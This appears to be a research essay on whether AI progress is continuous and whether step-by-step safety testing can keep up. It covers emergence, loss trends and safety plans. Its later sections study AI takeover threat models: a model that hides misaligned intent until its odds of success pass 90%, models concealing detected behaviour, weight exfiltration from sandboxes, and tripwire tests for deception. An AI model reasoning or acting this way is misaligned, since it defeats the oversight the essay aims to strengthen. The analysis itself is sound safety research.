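These studies predate the first reasoning models, but scores from 2025 and 2026 look smooth too. The record score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in early March 2026, or about 15 points a year. It rose in eight steps, the largest of which was 2.8 points, from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. That is a little over two months' progress at the average rate, and the uncertainty in a single model's score is often about as large.

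However, an industry-wide record looks smoother than any one company's results. Google and OpenAI took turns setting this one, so each company's models partly filled the gaps between the other's. A developer that relies on continuity to test its safeguards has to consider the jumps between its own models, which can be larger.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if smaller models lacked them and larger models had them. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose steeply. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests on today's model may give little warning of what the next one can do.

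Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The table also shows the result for a 100-token answer.

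| Accuracy on each token | All 10 tokens right | All 100 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | Almost never |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on each token rises by 10 points from the first row to the second and by 8 points from the second to the third, but the score on the ten-token test rises by 24 points and then by 47. On the longer test, a model with 90% accuracy looks unable to do the task at all, although it's most of the way to being able to do it. A researcher who gave partial credit would have seen steady improvement.

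Shah and colleagues caution that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and an attacker who gets through nine of a network's ten defences hasn't broken in. Such an ability can still arrive suddenly, but partial credit gives the developer a way to see it coming, provided that someone was measuring accuracy on the individual steps and knew roughly how many steps the whole task required.

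The same arithmetic helps explain why small changes in pretraining loss can matter so much. A model with average loss L on a passage of n tokens assigns that passage a probability of e^(−nL). OpenAI's loss fell by 0.127 between December 2025 and November 2026, which makes a typical 100-token passage of its code about 330,000 times as likely (e^12.7). The model didn't become 330,000 times as good at programming, because both probabilities are minute and there are many ways to write a working program. But a small gain on each token compounds over a long task. A mathematical proof also has to be right at every step, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI's breakthroughs on unsolved problems came close together.

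Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks they were tested on, even if one was small and trained on more text while the other was large and trained on less. This explains why some smaller models have abilities that researchers had thought only large models could have. But on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the score gave partial credit.

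If Du and colleagues are right, new abilities can appear suddenly even when loss falls smoothly, and a forecaster who only extrapolates earlier scores on the task will miss them. Developers behind the leader can look up what other models could do at a given loss, but the leader can't, because no earlier model has reached that loss.

Progress can be approximately continuous even if models improve suddenly on single tasks, as long as those gains come at different times. If a thousand abilities each switch on at a different loss, their average rises smoothly. The continuity assumption could fail if many abilities depended on one missing skill, such as noticing and correcting one's own mistakes over a long task, because they could all improve together once a model acquired it.

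The choice of scale can also create or hide a jump. METR's time horizon, a popular measure of progress, is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A fairly small improvement could therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a much larger one. Both are tenfold increases, so they look equally large on the usual chart.

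### The jump to reasoning models

The introduction of reasoning models in 2024 was probably the closest thing to a general jump in capability so far. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, a one-off jump, and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

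The size of the jump is clearest in models with nearly the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, AECI, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's post about Anthropic's loss curve, gives a score of 142.5 for o1, which came between them. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of the three but scored only 137.

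The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, which is about a year's progress at the 2025 rate. Before reasoning models, the frontier had been moving about half as fast, so in 2024 the same gain would have looked like two years' progress. This comparison is rough because the two indices aren't identical. A developer who forecast capability from pretraining alone would have been badly wrong.

The improvement in o1 looks less like a jump if one counts all the inputs. OpenAI had enormously increased the computation it used for large-scale reinforcement learning and for letting the model think for longer, which had both been close to zero. o1's scores rose steadily with each. Anthropic made a similar change in smaller steps. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

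It's also unclear how general the jump was. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone undetected. But the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may have been smoother.

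Capability rose gradually as the new input increased, which is consistent with Shah and colleagues' assumption. But hardly anyone outside the leading laboratories had been tracking that input before o1 came out. This makes the assumption less useful for forecasting, because a forecast based on known inputs can fail whenever somebody finds another one worth increasing.

### The break in OpenAI's loss trend

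OpenAI's record of pretraining loss appeared to show another sudden change, in early 2026. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 named models on OpenAI's chart, leaving out OpenAI's unnamed internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The change is large even at the low end of the estimates, but the exact ratio is uncertain because only five of the 13 models date from February 2026 or later. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, reports a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

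Standard scaling laws predict that if computation grows steadily, the loss should fall by less each year rather than more, because returns diminish. For the loss to fall seven times as fast on an unchanged scaling curve, the logarithm of effective computation (computation multiplied by gains from better methods) would have to grow at least seven times as fast.

Suppose OpenAI's effective computation for pretraining had been growing 11-fold a year before 2026, the rate that Shah and colleagues' figures imply for the industry. To produce the break, it would then have needed to grow 11^7, or almost 20 million-fold, in a year, which nobody could have managed. If it had only been doubling every year, the required growth would be 2^7, or 128-fold, a year. That is still very fast, but much more plausible for a company that had a lot of unused research and chips. So either OpenAI's pretraining had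 fallen well behind the industry's trend, or its new models don't lie on the old curve.

### Did two years of work arrive at once?

gw, the LessWrong writer who attributed the break to delayed research, argues for the first of these. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That is close to the date of the break.

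The timing of what followed also fits this explanation. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model that shared its pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which would put five or six months between that model and Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to scale up in one or more overlapping steps, using computing capacity it had already built. This explanation requires no new kind of progress, and gw thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its report.

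The older points on OpenAI's chart give gw some support. In the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.073. If the yearly drop had then shrunk by 20% to 30% each year because of diminishing returns, the loss would have reached 0.75 to 0.79 by November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's actual loss was 0.761. So the models of late 2026 are about where steady progress from GPT-4 might have put them, and the flat stretch before 2026 looks like the anomaly. This check is rough because it extrapolates from a single step between two models.

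OpenAI's change of tokenizer around the time of GPT-4o could also have exaggerated the flat stretch. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model more to predict in each piece, so the loss per piece rises even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were. But the change came long before February 2026, so it can't explain the steep fall since then.

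Anthropic's loss is a useful comparison because it has no flat stretch as long as OpenAI's. It fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.04 a year since April. This is roughly double the earlier rate, although comparing a released model with an unreleased one exaggerates the change. According to Techkoll, METR also finds a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026 but considers it less clear than OpenAI's, and thinks part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat period. The two companies used different test data, so the rates of change are more informative than the levels.

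Catching up therefore probably explains most of OpenAI's sevenfold break, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss would also fall faster. If it is the right explanation, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly, once the company has used up the stored research and spare capacity. If the steep fall continues through 2027, gw's explanation will become hard to defend.

### Inputs other than computation

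Whether the break was a jump also depends on which inputs are counted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. That is at most five times the computation used to train GPT-4. If training computation were the only input, the gain in capability since GPT-4 would look far out of proportion to it.

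机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A developer might stay at the frontier without going above 10^26 operations in a single run. It would still need an enormous amount of computation for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning. None of this shows up in the size of the final pretraining run. A regulator or safety team that tracked only the size of that run could see a large and apparently sudden gain in capability with hardly any change in its size.

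Better data also makes training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These improvements were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times per year. Such gains usually accumulate from many small changes in how people filter and collect text, which favours smooth progress.

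But Patel and Han think efficiency understates what better models contributed. As training runs grow, numbers overflow, chips run out of memory and training becomes unstable. A lot of research on model design has gone into removing these obstacles. Removing one may do nothing for a small model but let a developer train a far larger one. Research could therefore continue for years without visible results and then produce them all at once, much as gw thinks happened at OpenAI. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

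Research effort is harder to measure than computation, which is a problem for the assumption of approximate continuity. After almost any jump in capability, someone can point to the years of work that led up to it and conclude that the inputs had been rising gradually. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That would be consistent with approximate continuity if the AI's work counted as research effort. But developers need to measure the inputs beforehand to forecast capability, and a definition of research effort that can be adjusted afterward to fit any jump doesn't help them do that.

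### Why capability scores show no matching break

Pretraining loss isn't the same as general capability, and the usual measures of capability didn't change direction when OpenAI's loss did. METR's researchers expected that they might, since a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, MCI, has a break at that point. METR used MCI in its November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). (The doubling that METR found in its assessment of Anthropic concerned one company's models, and it started in late 2025.)

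Three of the same researchers proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. One model may get steadily closer to a solution over 50,000 tokens of reasoning, while another stops making progress after 5,000. A company can improve this ability, and with it the model's benchmark scores, with little change in the base model's loss. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined effect of the base model and the longer reasoning.

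OpenAI seems to have switched between pretraining and reasoning as its source of progress. From GPT-4o to o3, its models' AECI score rose by about 24 points a year while their loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by about 17 points a year while the loss fell by 0.141. So capability grew somewhat faster when pretraining had stalled. These averages cover 11 and 19 months, and the rate could have changed during the longer period, but they fit the idea that slower gains from reasoning partly offset faster gains from pretraining.

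METR says its notes are unfinished and less reviewed than its reports, and this one doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's view. Researchers could test the explanation by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. Models then couldn't make up for a weaker base by reasoning for longer, so OpenAI's scores should show a break in early 2026. If the scores still rose steadily, the loss data would be a poorer guide to capability than they appear.

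If the explanation is correct, the smooth curve of 2026 was partly luck, because gains from reasoning need not slow down just as pretraining speeds up. A company that improved both quickly at the same time could produce a much steeper rise in general capability, which would be hard to predict from either trend alone.

### Was it a jump relative to inputs?

The 2026 break probably didn't violate approximate continuity. General capability didn't visibly jump, and the most plausible cause of the fall in loss is a large rise in OpenAI's pretraining inputs, partly from earlier work. But outsiders haven't seen those inputs, so this remains a judgement.

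| Explanation | What better data would reveal | Jump relative to inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger training runs | New models lie on the old curve of loss against computation | No |
| Two years of research applied at once | Small experiments had already shown most of the gains before 2026 | Only if one ignores the earlier research |
| AI doing more of the research | Gains keep growing as the amount of AI research work rises | No, if AI's work counts as an input |
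| One unexpectedly powerful new method | Loss drops far below the old curve after little extra work | Yes |
| More code in the training data | Loss falls much less on other kinds of text | No, because general prediction improved less |

A chart of loss against training computation, which Raschka asked for, would separate the first explanation from the rest. OpenAI could learn more by running a version of Patel and Han's experiment, training one model with the old recipe and the new amount of computation, and another with the new recipe and the old amount. If the old recipe with the new computation produced most of the improvement, research would have mattered little. Distinguishing stored-up research from a new discovery would also require the dates of the earlier experiments and records of how many people, AI agents and chips they involved.

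The forecasts OpenAI made before training these models would be the most useful evidence for a safety plan. Kaplan says that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If OpenAI's staff predicted a loss of about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and roughly what the model could do, progress was continuous in the sense that matters to a developer, no matter how sharp the bend looked to outsiders. If the model surprised them, Shah and colleagues would have reason to worry even though the capability indices stayed on trend.

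## Is gradual progress enough to test safety along the way?

Shah and colleagues conclude that if capability rises smoothly with computation, data and research effort, a developer can test its safety methods on each system and correct them before building the next, so the methods never have to work on an arbitrarily capable AI. If its models are getting better at hacking, the developer can improve its detection of misuse before the models become dangerous. It can also harden its sandboxes before a model can copy its own weights out of them.

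The developer still has to know what its current models can do before it can extrapolate. Shah and colleagues think releasing models in stages helps, because users often discover abilities that the developer missed. Their plan can tolerate some surprises, but the less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and beyond some point adequate protection would be impractical.

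Gradual progress justifies testing safety along the way only if a test on today's model is good evidence about the next one and the developer has enough time to act on the result.

### Systems in between

In the 2022 post *Continuity Assumptions*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit defends step-by-step testing by contrasting a cliff with a very steep slope. They look the same from a distance, but only the slope has points between the bottom and the top. If AI capability rises like the slope, there will at some stage be systems that are fairly general but limited, better than people in one field but bad at planning a takeover, or inclined to deceive people but not good at it.

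If progress is gradual, developers probably get more than one try at alignment, because a method can fail on an AI that is too weak to do great damage. At least in principle, people could also align a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help align more capable ones. If capability jumped suddenly, they would have no such system to start from.

Kulveit describes a developer that trains a large model with roughly current methods and constantly tests it on "tripwires", tasks that give it a chance to deceive or betray its overseers. If progress is gradual, the model won't go from being bad at deception to killing everyone in a single training step. At some point it will try to deceive people and do it badly. The developer can then stop, find out which methods remove the tendency, and show other people a convincing example of the danger.

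Kulveit doesn't claim that continuity makes AI safe. People might align individual systems almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that even if alignment works on weaker systems, it must also work on the first one able to take over the world, because nobody could correct a failure on that system.

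This argument doesn't require a jump in capability. According to a comment on Kulveit's post, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves of AI progress afterwards. They doubt that these will be the curves with the most practical impact, or that anyone can identify them in advance. Another commenter explains how the argument works even if progress is slow:

1. At some point an AI becomes able to kill everyone, even if it approaches that point gradually.
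2. Developers have to train and test it in settings where it can't do this, because otherwise the test itself could be the disaster.
3. Once the AI is working in the real world, it does have that option, so it faces a choice that no test has covered.
4. The previous model was almost as capable, but it never had that choice either. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the new model.

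Kulveit could accept the first two steps. The disagreement is mainly about how much the behaviour of weaker systems reveals about stronger ones, and whether any single AI has to become able to take over.

Some failures should look much the same at every level of capability. If a model cheats because its grader is careless, a developer who fixes the grader on a weak model learns something that will probably be useful for a stronger one. But a model that behaves well only because it expects to lose is a different problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned model values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at −9, compared with 0 for behaving well. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth:

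p − 9 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 90%. Suppose p rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70%, 85% and 92% over six models. The first five behave perfectly and the sixth tries to take over, even though its chance of success is only seven points higher than the fifth's.

Kulveit's point about intermediate systems is a good reply to this example, which assumes that every model knows its chances exactly and hides its intentions perfectly. A weaker model would make mistakes. It might think it had a 95% chance of success when it had 30%, make its attempt, and fail. Developers can also create false opportunities, in which a model appears able to get away with something but can't. When a model falls for one, the developer learns about the problem without suffering the disaster.

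Models may not go on making such mistakes for long. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI point out that researchers who detected a worrying behaviour have sometimes also found the model trying to conceal it. A dangerous tendency may therefore be visible only briefly before models learn to hide it, and they can't rule out that it will never be visible. A developer could accidentally shorten that time by training away clumsy attempts at concealment and leaving the careful ones.

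Kulveit also questions whether there has to be a critical system. No single AI can kill everyone today, and Kulveit would rather keep it that way as AI improves than build one extremely powerful system and rely on it being nice. A commenter replies that people and their AI systems would then have to prepare defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, attempts to trick countries into nuclear war, and many other dangers before a hostile AI could exploit them. Some defences may be harder than the attacks. Defenders also have to obey laws, and an army might refuse to let even a trusted AI into the computers that control its nuclear weapons.

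If there were ten such dangers and a 95% chance of being ready for each, the chance of being ready for all ten would be about 60% (0.95^10), assuming the chances were independent. The commenter concedes that they aren't, and that people might survive one failure. But keeping every AI from becoming able to take over would clearly be a huge project, and testing models doesn't do that.

Gradual progress therefore doesn't refute the argument about the first critical try, but it does make tests on weaker systems more informative, because the last system people can safely test will be close in capability to the first dangerous one. How much more informative depends on whether misalignment becomes detectable early, and we can't infer that from smooth capability curves.

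### When progress outruns the reviewers

Filan put a different problem to Albanie. A researcher who tests a model has to run the experiment, think about the results and design a fix, which all takes calendar time. Approximate continuity doesn't limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time, so the next dangerous model may exist before anyone has understood the last one.

Albanie replied that the checks would come at shorter intervals. The developer would carefully measure how much research its AI could do and keep estimating how far ahead its safeguards would remain adequate. Filan restated this as a schedule in which the developer always knows that its safeguards will work for the next doubling of research input. When input has grown 1.3-fold, the developer starts working out the safeguards it will need after that doubling.

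Suppose a thorough safety review takes six weeks, or about 1.5 months, and successive doublings of input take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The review has to fit into the time it takes input to grow from 1.3 times to twice its starting level.

| Time for input to double | Growth in input during one review | Time available for the review | Does a six-week review fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9% | 7.5 months | Yes |
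| 6 months | 19% | 3.7 months | Yes |
| 3 months | 41% | 1.9 months | Only just |
| 1.5 months | 100% | 0.9 months | No |
| 0.75 months | At least 300% | 0.5 months | No |

The schedule works for 21 months and then fails, even if each doubling of input adds the same amount of capability. A developer tracking only capability against input would see nothing unusual.

Filan imagined milestones that arrived every three days and then every day and a half, too fast even for Google DeepMind's staff. Albanie agreed that the plan would then depend on AI doing much of the safety work, and called this "a fairly foundational component" when things move quickly. Filan contrasted the plan with *The Checklist*, an essay by Anthropic's Sam Bowman framed around automating safety research. Albanie said Google DeepMind's more varied portfolio would concentrate on that automation if progress accelerated.

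AI help with the review would have to keep getting faster to keep up with accelerating progress. Suppose AI instantly does nine tenths of the review, leaving people about four days of work. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the four-day review fits into the fourth, fifth and sixth doublings but not the seventh. Making the review ten times as fast would therefore gain the developer less than three months. The gain would last much longer if progress levelled off at a high speed.

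Shah and colleagues suggest measuring preparation in labour, meaning the thinking done by people and AI, instead of time. A change that looks sudden on a calendar would then look closer to the trend. This is a reasonable answer if AI speeds up safety work as much as capability research, and if people can trust the AI doing the safety work.

Albanie said that progress has to stop if the checks can't keep up. He described this as a consequence of the plan rather than one of its assumptions. A developer that can't show, for whatever reason, that it is safe to continue should stop. With this rule, step-by-step testing can in principle work at any speed of progress, provided developers follow it.

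Kulveit relies on the same possibility. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* asked whether a smooth climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours differed in practice from a jump. Kulveit said it did, because a developer whose oversight system reacts fast enough can halt the training run partway. The commenter replied that even a climb that took a year or two might leave too little time to solve the hard safety problems, and that competition might make a pause impossible. Another commenter argued that a smooth change is equivalent to a jump once it happens faster than people can observe it, decide what to do and act.

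### Gradual risk, sudden harm

Capability can also rise gradually while its consequences arrive all at once. Mowshowitz calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell", partly because it seems to imply that behaviour will change as gradually as capability. He expects AI systems to change their behaviour abruptly when they become capable enough for a new strategy to work, like the sixth model in the example above. He adds that a risk can grow gradually and then materialise suddenly.

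Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in its first month of use, and the risk doubles each month, reaching 16% in the fifth. After five months, there is still a 72% chance that nothing has gone wrong. If nothing has, the developer's record is the same as it would be for a perfectly safe system, even though the risk has become intolerable. Counting past disasters is therefore a poor way to measure this kind of risk. The developer needs earlier signs, such as failed attempts or near misses.

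Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the best argument for expecting future jumps in capability. For instance, many abilities might appear together once a model's reasoning became coherent enough. They point out that asking a model to write out its reasoning helps only if the model is large enough. This apparent threshold is the size at which written reasoning overtakes answering directly, and average performance with written reasoning improves smoothly as models grow. They add that large jumps are rare even though many technologies have thresholds, so they expect crossing a threshold to have little effect.

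They also searched for tasks on which models had jumped from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. They found only a few, including GPT-3's results on a set of math word problems and GPT-4's on a test of whether a model can judge a past decision without being misled by how it turned out. Both jumps came with about a tenfold increase in training computation. Since the harms they worry about most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably, a partial improvement would usually give some warning.

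This is a good reply to the claim that capability will jump, but not to Mowshowitz's point about behaviour, because a model can get steadily better at planning and still change what it does with its plans. It also doesn't cover thresholds in the outside world. For example, a modest improvement in mathematical ability could be enough to break an encryption method that had protected everyone's data until then.

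A possible example came in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes joint statements in which American security agencies and eight technology companies, after recent advances in cryptography, urged a rapid switch to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Mowshowitz was still waiting for a clearer picture, but took the episode as a reminder that AI will gain abilities in ways nobody anticipated.

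Abilities can appear without a new model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that someone outside the company might find a better way to use a model that is already public. If the method needed only ordinary access, users everywhere could suddenly do things that no safety test had covered. Collman and colleagues note that prompting models to reason step by step unlocked abilities people thought the models lacked.

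Collman and colleagues also object to testing at fixed intervals. OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective computation more than doubled. That schedule assumes that no dangerous ability will appear after a smaller increase, such as 1.5-fold. Because many abilities improve together, a model that crosses a threshold on the developer's list may also have crossed one that the developer didn't think to list. A developer can reduce these risks by testing more often and for more abilities, but it can't know that it has tested enough.

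### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano has long been associated with the idea that AI progress is continuous. Kulveit writes that a 2018 post by Christiano answered most of the common objections to this idea. Christiano later debated the subject with Yudkowsky, and neither changed his mind much. Yet in November 2026 Christiano warned that AI might take over within a year.

Christiano began the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto organised by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thought there was about a 50% chance of this happening within three years if AI development continued as fast as possible.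 The following week he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

Christiano had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but he said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited METR's findings about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced in about a month.

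Christiano's warning is compatible with approximate continuity. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main worry for the very short term is that AI development will be automated, which would rapidly increase the quality and quantity of research labour. Shah and colleagues' assumption allows for such a fast rise in an input. But Christiano sees very little chance that the transition will look smooth, and thinks it quite likely that a rapid intelligence explosion would at some point produce systems that developers can't control.

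He also doubts that developers would notice problems in time and respond appropriately, because their risk assessment and governance probably aren't mature enough. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, so he too relies on something like bootstrapping.

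His point about security creates a problem for Albanie's rule that progress should stop if the checks can't keep up. If a company stops because its newest model seems dangerous, an attacker could still steal the model and the methods that produced it, then carry on without the company's safeguards. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve, so he wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now, before there is anything much more dangerous to steal.

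Christiano admits that few people share his view that companies should stop now. His probabilities are personal judgements, and Erdil, who expects slower progress, would presumably put the risk for the next year much lower. The argument about security doesn't depend on those numbers, because a company that expects to stop in an emergency needs good security before the emergency comes, whenever that is.

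### If capability jumps anyway

A developer that expects gradual progress should still know what it would do if an experiment produced a far more capable model than anyone had predicted. Mowshowitz thinks developers can plan mostly for continuous progress, but he wants a plan for this case too, even a less detailed one. He describes Google's current answer as pushing "the big red alarm button". That leaves open who can press it, when they must, and what happens afterwards. There would be little time and great pressure not to press it, so he wants companies to make strong commitments in advance.

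A developer could use Shah and colleagues' three limits on acceptable surprises (not too large, too frequent or too general) to decide when to halt work, but Mowshowitz notes that it isn't clear how much is too much. The developer could make the limits precise by writing down a forecast before each training run. It might then halt work if a model beat the forecast for a dangerous skill by more than the safeguards allowed for, if another surprise came before anyone had explained the last one, or if the model beat its forecasts for several unrelated skills at once.

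Such a rule would often cause false alarms, because forecasts of individual benchmark scores have been wrong by about 18 points on average and the limit is 20 points. The first response should therefore be mild, such as a few days' pause while staff check the result. A longer halt could follow if they couldn't explain it. Waiting for proof of danger would be a mistake, because tests can miss abilities. Collman and colleagues complain that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule an alarming result but gave it no way to detect a falsely reassuring one.

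Decisions to halt work have to keep pace with the research. A committee that meets once a month is too slow if input doubles every three weeks. One solution would be to let a single person on duty stop training and internal use immediately, but require several people, including some who don't work on the model, to agree before either restarts. A mistaken halt would then delay work by a few days.

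Companies have published little about what they would do next. Collman and colleagues, who reviewed five companies' frameworks from early 2025 or earlier, ask what Google DeepMind would do after a warning sign of deceptive alignment, and how quickly. They also find that Anthropic had removed a commitment to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. The other four frameworks had never included one. A company that hasn't set money aside, or warned its customers and investors, will find it much harder to pause.

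After a jump, the developer would first have to take the new model out of use, even for research, and secure the weights and the details of how it was made. It could go back to its previous model, whose test results would still be valid. It would then have to test the new model almost from the beginning, because the old forecasts and safety margins had just failed. If the jump came from a new way of using a public model, stopping training wouldn't help, and the developer would have to restrict access or withdraw the model. It couldn't do either if people had already downloaded the weights. The developer would also have to decide whom to warn, since another company might soon make the same discovery.

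## What do safety plans assume without listing it?

Halting work on a dangerous model achieves little if another company is about to build the same thing, and a company that has promised to halt may not do it. None of Google DeepMind's five assumptions covers either problem. The plan needs at least four more premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of a few central developers.
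2. AI can do safety research well, and speeds it up about as much as it speeds up capability research.
3. A developer stops when it can't show that going on is safe.
4. Good safeguards cost little enough for competitors to adopt them too.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge some of these in passing but leave them off their list.

### Who gets dangerous AI first

The plan's defences against misuse, such as security and access restrictions, only work if attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. Shah and colleagues concede that they assume dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from "centralized development", and that this may stop being true.

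One concern is that dangerous capabilities can come from combining several components. Suppose a hacking system consists of a language model, ordinary security tools, and a program that coordinates them. The system is hard to build, but each part is easy to copy. If the model's developer adds safeguards, an attacker can replace the model with a similar one that lacks them, so no single developer can block access to the system.

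A more immediate problem is that other developers catch up. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Suppose an American model becomes able to break into power-grid software in January 2027. If American models lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, a Chinese model could do the same between July 2027 and January 2028. If its developer publishes the weights, the American company's access restrictions will no longer protect the grid. The restrictions will have given the grid's operators an extra 6 to 12 months, which helps only if the operators use the time to fix their software.

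Shah and colleagues do include work of this kind, such as using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, which they call societal readiness. In their plan it is one of several layers of defence. If dangerous capabilities spread within a year, societal readiness has to become the main layer, and developers should give defenders access to new models well before everyone else.

Faster progress doesn't help the defenders. If AI research moves twice as fast, a competitor six months behind is twice as far behind in capability, but the operators still have only six months to prepare for any particular attack.

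The American lead over China may be more secure than it looks. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that much Chinese progress comes from "drafting off" American progress, as a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. If so, the followers would slow down when the leaders did, although they can also steal what they need.

So a few developers still reach new capabilities first, but others soon have them too. This matters for misalignment as well, because a handful of careful companies can align their own models but not one that someone else trains a year later.

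### AI as a safety researcher

Shah and colleagues can put off the hardest risks only if safety research keeps up with AI progress. They expect AI to help with safety research tasks such as coding experiments, creating datasets and building models that grade other models. Capability researchers do the same tasks, so AI should speed up both kinds of research at "roughly similar rates". They don't know whether this will last. If AI speeds up capability research more, they say, developers may have to invest more in applying it to safety.

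The best evidence that AI can do safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator for a score. The agents could see one another's results and continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

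On each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

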